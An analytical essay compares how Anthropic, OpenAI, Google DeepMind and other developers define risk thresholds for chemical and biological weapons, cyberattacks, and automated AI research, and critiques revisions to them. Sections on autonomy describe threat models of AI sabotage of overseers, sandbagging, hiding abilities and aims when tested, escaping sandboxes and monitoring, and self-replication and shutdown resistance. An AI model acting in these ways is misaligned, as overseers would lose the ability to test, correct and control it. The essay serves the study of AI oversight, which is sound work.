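CB-2 is for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains in version 3.4 (8 July 2026) that a well-resourced team could use such a model to do all the work, from designing an agent to deploying it, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds.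 The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

In Version 2 (15 April 2025), a model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent. (The CDC is the main US public health agency, and OpenAI describes agents of this class as deadly and easily transmitted.) The second is that it can use tools and equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. This second threat need not be new, because OpenAI also counts agents that governments already regulate.

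A model could meet one of CB-2 and the expert condition without meeting the other, although the two are similar. If a model enabled an expert to develop a new agent but gave no help with deploying it, OpenAI could call the model Critical, while Anthropic could say that it fell short of the "end-to-end" work that CB-2 requires. Anthropic also judges severity by the consequences of an attack, whereas OpenAI judges it by the type of agent. A disease that killed a small share of the people it infected could do as much damage as COVID-19 if it spread widely enough, but it might not be deadly enough for OpenAI's comparison.

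The frameworks differ more in what developers say they will do at a threshold than in how they define it. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share advice on early detection with policymakers. Its non-binding recommendations for the whole industry go much further and include security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

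OpenAI has begun to measure abilities close to both of its conditions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests that the company reported in November 2026:

- Sequitur Research, an outside group, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, using harmless stand-in organisms. This is relevant to the autonomy condition.
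- In EUREKA-Bench, the model had to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI graded their novelty separately from their accuracy. The company reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.
- In Bio-Probe, the model estimated how likely experiments were to support particular hypotheses. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers.

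EUREKA-Bench and Bio-Probe are only loosely relevant to the expert condition, since a model can be inventive in computational biology without being able to help anyone build a weapon. The simulated workflow is closer to what the autonomy condition describes, but a simulation leaves out problems such as equipment failing or cultures dying for no known reason.

Google DeepMind has no upper tier in this area, so its framework lacks a further step at which the company would have to strengthen its safeguards again. The omission matters less for detecting danger, because a model that could replace a world-leading specialist would almost certainly have reached CBRN uplift level 1 already by giving enough help to poorer and less skilled people.

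### Five other developers

| Developer | Version | Weapons | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Significant uplift to someone trying to develop and use a weapon |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Expert-level interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably |
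| Meta | 2025 | Chemical, biological | Uniquely enabling a listed scenario; separate outcomes for low- or moderate-skill and high-skill actors |
| G42 | February 2025 | Biological | Help with creating biological threats |
| Magic | 2024 | Biological | Assistance with biological weapons |

Amazon's threshold is the closest of these to CB-1 and High because it concerns people without expertise, but it seems harder to reach. A model could give a novice "meaningful" or "significant" help and still leave that person likely to fail, whereas Amazon requires that the novice succeed reliably. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta treats a skilled person's access to a known type of biological weapon as a separate outcome.

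### How Anthropic's upper threshold changed

Anthropic has worded its upper threshold in three ways since March 2025.

| Wording introduced | Who gets help | How much help | Weapons and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantial uplift, for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; no level of harm |
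| Probably version 3.0, 24 February 2026 | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Chemical and biological; damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
| Version 3.3, 26 May 2026, retained in 3.4 | A well-resourced team | Replacing a scarce, world-leading specialist | New chemical and biological; consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

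The wording in the middle row appears in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The changelog lists no change to the threshold in that version, so the wording probably dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite.

Under that wording, a model only had to "significantly help" a team that might already include experts. A model that saved such a team months of reading and programming would arguably have done so, even if it supplied nothing the team lacked. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already met the threshold, read literally. A developer can't use a threshold that most new models have passed to decide when to strengthen its safeguards.

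Anthropic writes that it revised the threshold in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the policy changes since the previous report.

One objection is that Anthropic changed the threshold as its models approached it. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, calls the revision a softening because the threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that replace scarce expertise.

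That is right about the amount of help, but the revision lowered the threshold for harm. Version 3.1 required a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, while under version 3.4 a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 is enough.

The new wording also resembles Anthropic's 2025 position. In the appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic defined substantial uplift as bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Version 3.4 likewise describes a model raising a competent team to the level of the world's best. On this reading, the looser wording of early 2026 was an exception that Anthropic corrected after about three months.

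The revision restored the 2025 threshold but also changed it. Version 2.2 had listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as an example of uplift. A state programme that already employs world-leading specialists doesn't need to recruit one, so a model that only made it faster would seem to fall outside CB-2. Anthropic explains that it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for threat actors.

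In September 2026, however, Anthropic reported finding roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for military use.

The timing also supports the critics. In the same report, Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been well below the point at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It wrote that the evidence for its current models was no longer certain and that "we cannot make that same assurance". The early-2026 wording roughly described helping sophisticated users, so if Anthropic had kept it, it would have had trouble arguing by September that its models were below the threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed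 the wording for that reason, and the defect it identified in the old text was real.

Anthropic could have addressed the defect by keeping the old wording as an intermediate threshold and adding the new one above it. For automated research, it writes that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. But for weapons, it left a wide gap between a model that can help an undergraduate and a model that can replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

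The revision may have had little effect on what users can do with the models. The Western Journal quotes Anthropic as saying that it has applied stronger safeguards to recent models such as Claude Fable 5, restricting a wide range of biological research queries with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's planned protections for CB-2 are also the same in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The revision changed when the company would have to announce that a model had crossed the threshold, and when its recommendation of much tighter security would apply.

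### Hard cases

The table applies a plain reading of each text to five cases. A developer's own staff might read it differently.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert gets help with a known agent, but novices could not use the advice | Neither threshold | Neither tier | Possibly, if the expert has limited resources |
| A novice gets help with one stage only | CB-1 only if the novice can manage the other stages | High only if the stage was what prevented the novice from creating the agent | Depends on the added expected harm |
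| The model makes a known, regulated biological agent without human help | CB-1 | Critical | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| A state programme with its own specialists works faster | Probably neither | Probably neither | Outside the group described |
| A novice makes a known chemical agent that could kill dozens of people | Probably not CB-1 | High on the wording, but not on the definition of severe harm | Probably not |

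The gap for experts working with known agents is narrower than it looks, because a model that can guide a novice can usually guide an expert too. Most models that help experts in this way will therefore already have reached CB-1 or High. The gap includes only models whose advice is useful just to people with years of training. Developers may have left it open because such people need less help. But expertise is specific, and a chemist with a doctorate may know little about growing viruses. OpenAI might treat that chemist as a novice, depending on how it interprets "basic relevant technical background".

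Whether helping a novice with a single stage meets the threshold depends on whether the text joins the stages with "and" or "or". In version 2.2, the summary table described help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix said "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Significant help with production alone would have met the appendix's wording, but the summary table's wording also required that the model help with deployment or that the novice be able to manage it unaided. Version 3.4 uses "and". OpenAI's High tier covers only creating the threat, so a model that only helped novices deploy an agent they already had would not reach it.

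The frameworks differ most on the model that works alone. OpenAI would have to classify it as Critical and halt further development until the company had suitable safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, the same model meets CB-1 because it gives a novice very significant help with a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 only if it can also do the work of a leading specialist on something new. Anthropic would keep its existing ASL-3 protections.

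For a chemical agent, it is unclear whether small attacks count toward the threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers biological and chemical misuse relatively low-stakes when a company hosts the model itself, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This reasoning does not apply to open-weight models, because the developer cannot take them back after the first attack.

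## Cyberattack thresholds

Developers' cyberattack thresholds depend more on what a model can do, and to which computer systems, than their biological weapons thresholds do. Developers define the biological thresholds mostly by the kind of person a model could help.

The definitions rely on a few technical terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. An end-to-end operation includes every stage of an attack, from studying the target to achieving the goal. A hardened target is a well-protected system, though developers have not agreed on how well protected it must be.

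### OpenAI's two tiers

Under Version 2 of OpenAI's framework (15 April 2025), a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or both the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI's concern at this tier is that attacks of familiar kinds could become numerous enough to shift the advantage from defenders to attackers.

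OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them "without human intervention". The second is that the model, given only a high-level goal, can devise a new cyberattack strategy and carry it out end to end against hardened targets. OpenAI fears that a lone actor could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

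OpenAI requires security controls for a High model, and safeguards against misuse before release. It also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cyber is the only category that clearly triggers this last requirement. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitoring the company relies on to control every other risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI has the same duty to halt development as in biology.

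The same commentary calls the High threshold vague and raises a concern about the word "automating", because a model could give human hackers an enormous boost before it automates anything. OpenAI could still classify such a model as High, since the threshold presents automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. The commentary also describes the Critical threshold as one that "sounds extremely high", but OpenAI placed Astra at that level less than seventeen months after adopting the wording.

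OpenAI's published evidence for that verdict helps show how it interprets the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. These results are relevant to the exploit condition but provide little evidence about the attack condition. Two products are fewer than "many" critical systems, so OpenAI presumably generalized from them and from its benchmark results. OpenAI's summary describes work "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention" because a person could still choose the targets and check the results.

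### Google DeepMind's test of added harm

Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold, Cyber uplift level 1. Under version 3.1 of its framework (17 April 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it provides enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition doesn't specify an attacker, target or technique. As with the company's weapons threshold, evaluators have to estimate how much harm the model would add, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend only on what a model can do.

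Google DeepMind's threshold gives no figure for "severe scale". OpenAI's definition of severe harm is more concrete, since it includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it leaves open whether many small harms can together count as severe. If a typical attack cost its victim $50,000, four million attacks would cause $200 billion in damage. Expected harm is a sum, so in principle it would include all of them, but the phrase "high impact" suggests that Google DeepMind means attacks that are each serious.

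OpenAI would call a powerful model Critical if it met either condition, even if the company kept it from the public. Google DeepMind could also find that such a model had reached its threshold, because its framework defines capability levels by the risk a model may pose without mitigations. Read without that definition, the threshold would exclude the model, since a model that no attacker can reach gives no uplift and adds no harm. Google DeepMind considers the scope of deployment only later, when it assesses the remaining risk, and could then judge that risk acceptable.

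The two companies differ more clearly in what they must do once a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards for a Critical model even if it never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind must protect an unreleased model from theft, but it requires deployment mitigations against misuse only when it releases a model externally. It also schedules its full capability assessment before a model's first external release, so a model it never releases might not be formally assessed.

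### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the wording of member companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table paraphrases the thresholds of three of these companies.

| Developer and threshold | What the model does | Person or target specified |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automates an end-to-end compromise | A corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor login |
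| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automates the discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities before defenders can find and fix them | Popular, well-secured software |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | Individuals or corporations |
| Microsoft, High | Gives meaningful uplift in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks | A person of low to medium skill |
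| Microsoft, Critical | Gives meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables new and effective strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled person for the vulnerabilities; a well-resourced expert for the strategies |
| Amazon | Gives material uplift in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber work |

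Microsoft also has Low and Medium levels, for models that collect public information or partly automate crude attacks such as phishing.

Meta defines a hardened target most clearly, because an evaluator can check whether a network is fully patched and uses multi-factor login. OpenAI doesn't explain what separates the "reasonably hardened" targets in its High tier from the "hardened" ones in its Critical tier. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges limited consensus on security best practices.

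The forum nevertheless sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds: significant help for people with little expertise, and attacks that a model carries out end to end without human intervention. Its own table only partly supports this. Microsoft and Amazon specify a person's skill, but the definitions quoted from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't mention novices. OpenAI's and Meta's definitions include full automation, while those from Google DeepMind and for Microsoft's upper two tiers do not. The companies may well have similar dangers in mind, but an evaluator working only from these definitions would have to run different tests for each company.

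Zero-day vulnerabilities appear in nearly all of the frameworks, but at different levels. Microsoft gives chains of zero-day exploits as an example of what could qualify a model as High. OpenAI reserves zero-day exploits for Critical, and the model must produce them without human help in many hardened systems. Microsoft's Critical tier and OpenAI's attack condition both refer to novel strategies against hardened targets, but a model could meet Microsoft's version by helping an expert, while OpenAI's requires the model to do the work itself.

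Microsoft is unusual in considering expert attackers. The forum observes that frameworks generally contain little about how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. These groups probably gain less from each piece of advice, but they are better able to use a new exploit against an important target.

### Why cyber is harder to fence off than biology

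Defenders need the same ability as attackers, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and a working exploit helps prove the flaw is serious. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, the hacking model released to vetted customers in November 2026, to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A developer that trained this ability out of its models would take it from defenders too. Restricting access has fewer drawbacks, but the developer must then decide who counts as a defender.

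Biology is also dual-use, but software defences can spread much faster than vaccines. Google DeepMind considers this difference when deciding how strongly to protect a model from theft. It recommends the same security level for its weapons and cyber thresholds, but for different reasons. For weapons, it emphasizes how difficult it is to build defences against some threats. For cyber, it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal the model, but argues that automated defence and social adaptation make stricter security hard to justify, given that it would hinder innovation. This argument depends on organizations installing software fixes, which many do slowly.

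Cyberattacks also range from petty fraud to disabling a power grid, and the skills overlap, whereas a biological threshold can focus on a fairly short list of very dangerous agents. A cyber threshold low enough to stop every harmful use would restrict ordinary security work, but one that covers only catastrophes would allow a lot of crime. The forum adds that today's advanced capabilities may become common defensive practice, so a threshold with fixed wording may end up describing routine work.

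Test results depend heavily on the computing budget. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of finding a working exploit on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and over 99% after five hundred. An attacker needs only one success and can usually tell when an exploit works, so the failures cost little beyond computing time. A novice growing a virus can't retry so cheaply. None of the cyber thresholds in the forum's table states a budget, so two companies could test the same model and honestly report opposite results because one of them paid for more attempts.

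The choice of target matters just as much. A model that easily compromises a neglected network may fail against one with current patches and alert staff. Many tests use capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles with a known solution, and the forum warns that models may have seen published solutions during training. Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, are more realistic but may have no defenders. Testing without defenders can make models look more dangerous than they are, while a small budget can make them look safer.

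### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic had no firm cyber threshold even before it dropped cyber operations from its list. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary, notes that the company's October 2024 policy said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The 2025 policy kept that status. The Frontier Model Forum quotes its entry as describing an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with examples such as finding new chains of zero-day exploits. The forum lists this wording beside other companies' thresholds, which makes Anthropic's position look firmer than it was.

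The forum wrote on 13 February 2026 that every member company had a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Eleven days later, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, which has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic's notes on the changes in versions 3.1 to 3.3 don't mention a cyber threshold.

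Anthropic does not appear to have explained specifically why it left cyber out. Version 3.0 says that the company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. Most cyberattacks are far less severe than what Anthropic means by catastrophic risk. But one of its examples of such a risk is destabilizing global systems, and an attack that disabled power and payments across several countries would arguably count. The general explanation therefore doesn't fully justify leaving cyber out.

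Anthropic still has other ways to address the danger. It cites cyber benchmarks, including CyberGym and Cybench, in its reports on new models. Since version 3.1, its policy has explicitly allowed it to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, which would include after a worrying cyber result. Some of the recommendations in version 3.0 are also broader than the thresholds they accompany. Once a model can help novices make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause "catastrophic harm". Taken literally, that includes catastrophic harm from a cyberattack.

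This is a weak substitute for a threshold, because progress in biology triggers the recommendation. If a model were excellent at hacking but poor at biology, no threshold would require Anthropic to make the argument. Without a cyber threshold, Anthropic's Risk Reports also don't have to include a verdict that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's. But omitting a threshold, unlike wording one vaguely, at least doesn't suggest a commitment that Anthropic hasn't made.

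### A model that finds flaws but cannot break in

Suppose a hypothetical model can find many unknown flaws in widely used open-source software but cannot complete a network intrusion. Whether it reaches the developers' cyber thresholds depends on whether it can also write working exploits for those flaws.

| Developer | The model only finds flaws | The model also writes working exploits |
|---|---|---|
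| OpenAI | High only if finding flaws was the bottleneck | High; Critical if it works alone across many hardened critical systems |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the added expected harm | Depends on the added expected harm, but more likely |
| Meta | No threshold | Cyber 2, if the exploits are reliable, defenders are slower and no other model would do |
| Microsoft | Possibly High | Critical, if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws |
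| Amazon | Below the threshold | Over it, if the help goes well beyond existing tools |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

Because the model fails at network intrusion, it does not meet Meta's Cyber 1 threshold or OpenAI's attack condition, but neither company requires intrusion for its other cyber thresholds. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest tier, by meeting either of two conditions, so it can get there without ever completing an attack.

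Under Microsoft's tiers, the invented model might meet the Critical definition more easily than the High one, even though Critical is the higher tier. To be High, a model must help someone create and conduct a highly disruptive attack, which is difficult if it can't get into a network. The Critical definition only requires it to help a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities.

Google DeepMind could reach different verdicts on the same model depending on who used it first. The flaws the model found would add little expected harm if software maintainers ran it first and users installed the fixes promptly, but the added harm could be severe if attackers had it six months before the maintainers did.

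## Thresholds for autonomy and automated AI research

Safety frameworks have used "autonomy" for three different dangers: a model might copy and sustain itself, do the research that produces better AI, or work against the people who oversee it, for example by hiding its abilities or tampering with its safeguards. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It could speed up a laboratory's research enormously without ever copying itself, and a model that was poor at research could still do great damage if its developer gave it unrestricted access.

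OpenAI's 2023 framework grouped self-improvement and replication under one heading, Model Autonomy. Version 2 separated them, and the three largest developers now treat the two dangers quite differently.

| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, Version 2 (15 April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies and sustains itself | No threshold | Under study, no tiers | No threshold |
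| The model does AI research | One threshold, with two ways to meet it | High and Critical | An acceleration level and an automation level |
| The model works against its overseers | One threshold | Under study, no tiers | Exploratory levels |

### How replication lost its place

In 2024, Anthropic demoted its original replication trigger to a checkpoint. It describes the trigger as an attempt to have some threshold in place while the company learned more about the threats. By version 2.2 (14 May 2025), the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without help, and Anthropic mentioned replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns replication.

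OpenAI moved replication to a Research Category in 2025 because it thought the threat model was not yet mature. It defines the danger as a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". The last condition excludes much of what would otherwise count as replication. If a model hacked into servers to house its copies, it would be using cyber abilities, so OpenAI would deal with it under the cyber tiers. If it rented the servers with money from fraud, it could still fall under replication.

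There is a reasonable case for the demotion. A copy of a model on a rented server does little harm by itself, and other thresholds already cover the harm it might go on to do, such as hacking or helping to make a weapon. But a developer may be unable to switch off a copy that isn't on its own computers. A cyber threshold tests whether a model can break into a system, which is little evidence of whether anyone could stop it afterwards.

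### Models that work against their overseers

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies to AI systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access, and have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

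The threshold depends on what a system could do "if directed toward this goal", so even a well-behaved model can cross it. The model's inclinations matter only afterwards, when Anthropic argues that the model is safe. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's plan at this threshold is mostly to report on the models' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring and the overall risk.

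Anthropic states its conclusions in this area as estimates of risk. In 2025 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic makes a layered argument that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. That would weaken several layers at once, since a model that knows it is being tested can hide both its skills and its aims.

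Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no tier for models that deceive people or evade oversight. It lists "sandbagging" (performing worse in tests than in real use) and "undermining safeguards" as Research Categories. If a model is rated High or Critical in biology, cyber or self-improvement, the argument for its safeguards must hold even if the model tries to undermine them. A deceptive model rated below High in all three areas would not trigger this requirement. Google DeepMind has exploratory levels for instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to understand its situation and get around oversight.

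### What counts as automated research

Developers worry that automated AI research could become self-reinforcing. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's 2023 framework on a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". Such a system could gain abilities faster than anyone could test them. Developers' thresholds for this danger use different measures and baselines.

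| Threshold | Condition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost | The company's own staff; no year |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress runs at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | The expected rate, and the fastest extended rate observed, without significant help from AI; no year |
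| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time, kept up for several months | Progress in 2024 |
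| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI progress substantially | Historical rates; no year |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Google's own teams; no year |

The framework versions are the same as in the previous table. Anthropic's threshold nominally covers research in other fields too, such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research, where it thinks models are strongest and easiest to assess.

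Substitution is a demanding test. If Anthropic's research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion would meet the condition, but models that did 95% of it for free would not. The acceleration route exists partly to cover cases of near-complete automation, since a laboratory with 95% of its research automated could progress very fast while still employing people.

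In July 2026, Anthropic revised the acceleration route to address cases where AI tools greatly speed up progress but slower growth in computing power offsets the gain. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case, because the overall pace might not change. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. This exclusion could frustrate readers who want to know how much research AI is doing, since a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research and remain below the threshold.

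OpenAI's High tier gives a much earlier warning. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges that it is not set too high, because models below it are not frightening in this respect. When a model reaches this tier, OpenAI only has to have security controls that meet its High standard. Anthropic also had an early threshold in version 2.2 of its framework, but version 3.4 does not include it. It applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and it required ASL-3 security and a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

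The Critical threshold has drawn more criticism. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the lagging indicator allows about three years of progress before OpenAI has to act. That figure is fair, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to 35 months of progress. The essay also says that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or specify how many months count as "several". These objections don't apply to the leading indicator, which could in principle be met before any acceleration shows up. But OpenAI doesn't say how it would recognize a superhuman research scientist, so the lagging indicator may be easier to apply in practice.

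### Why doubled progress means 81-fold growth

Anthropic explains doubled progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the effective scale of its models grows ninefold:

3 × 3 = 9

Double the rate of progress means two normal years of growth in one year. Growth compounds, so the result is 81-fold rather than 18-fold:

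9 × 9 = 9² = 81

On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, if sustained for a year, compared with 9², or 81-fold, for a doubled pace. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently.

Doubling the researchers' output is a weaker condition than doubling progress. Better research mostly improves the algorithms, while computing power grows as fast as the company can buy and install it. If twice the output doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year instead of threefold. With computing power still growing threefold, effective scale would rise 27-fold:

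3 × 9 = 27 = 9^1.5

That is one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold without extra computing power, the company would need algorithmic efficiency to rise 27-fold, three times its usual pace. Even the 27-fold figure is generous, because twice as many ideas don't help much if researchers have to test them on the same machines.

Figures from inside Anthropic fit this pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the same period, outside reviewers estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled. The figure of 12 may be far too high, because it comes from informal polls and interviews and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but even a true twelvefold gain would be compatible with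 doubled progress.

### Claude's share of the work and OpenAI's "research intern"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, critics soon cited the figure as evidence that the company was racing.

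No threshold in the table counts the share of tasks that a model leads. At 26%, Anthropic is plainly far from replacing all its researchers. The effect on speed is harder to judge. If the tasks took equal time, one after another, and Claude finished its share instantly, the work as a whole would speed up by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude would have to lead half of the tasks on those terms to double the speed. So the 26% can't account for a doubling by itself, and most of any larger gain would have to come from models helping with the tasks that people still lead.

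OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term describes a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

OpenAI's High tier measures a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, not its seniority, so an AI research intern could reach it despite being junior to the mid-career engineer the tier describes. Thousands of interns working around the clock might help a research team more than one experienced engineer per researcher would, or they might produce more work than anyone could check. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare its researchers' output with their 2024 output. In 2025, OpenAI found that its o3 and o4-mini models were below High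 in self-improvement. It does not appear to have published an assessment of whether the intern would reach that tier.

### Anthropic decides that it has crossed the line

Anthropic has changed its position during 2026. Its February Risk Report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

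In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", so it did not consider the threshold crossed. METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. Either verdict was defensible with an estimate so close to the limit. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models of 15 July were below the threshold.

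METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

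METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. The cause matters because the threshold excludes a doubling that comes from hiring or computing power. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, although it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

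METR itself gives two reasons to think its estimate is too high, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, while messier work improves more slowly. Anthropic's records may also understate its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper.

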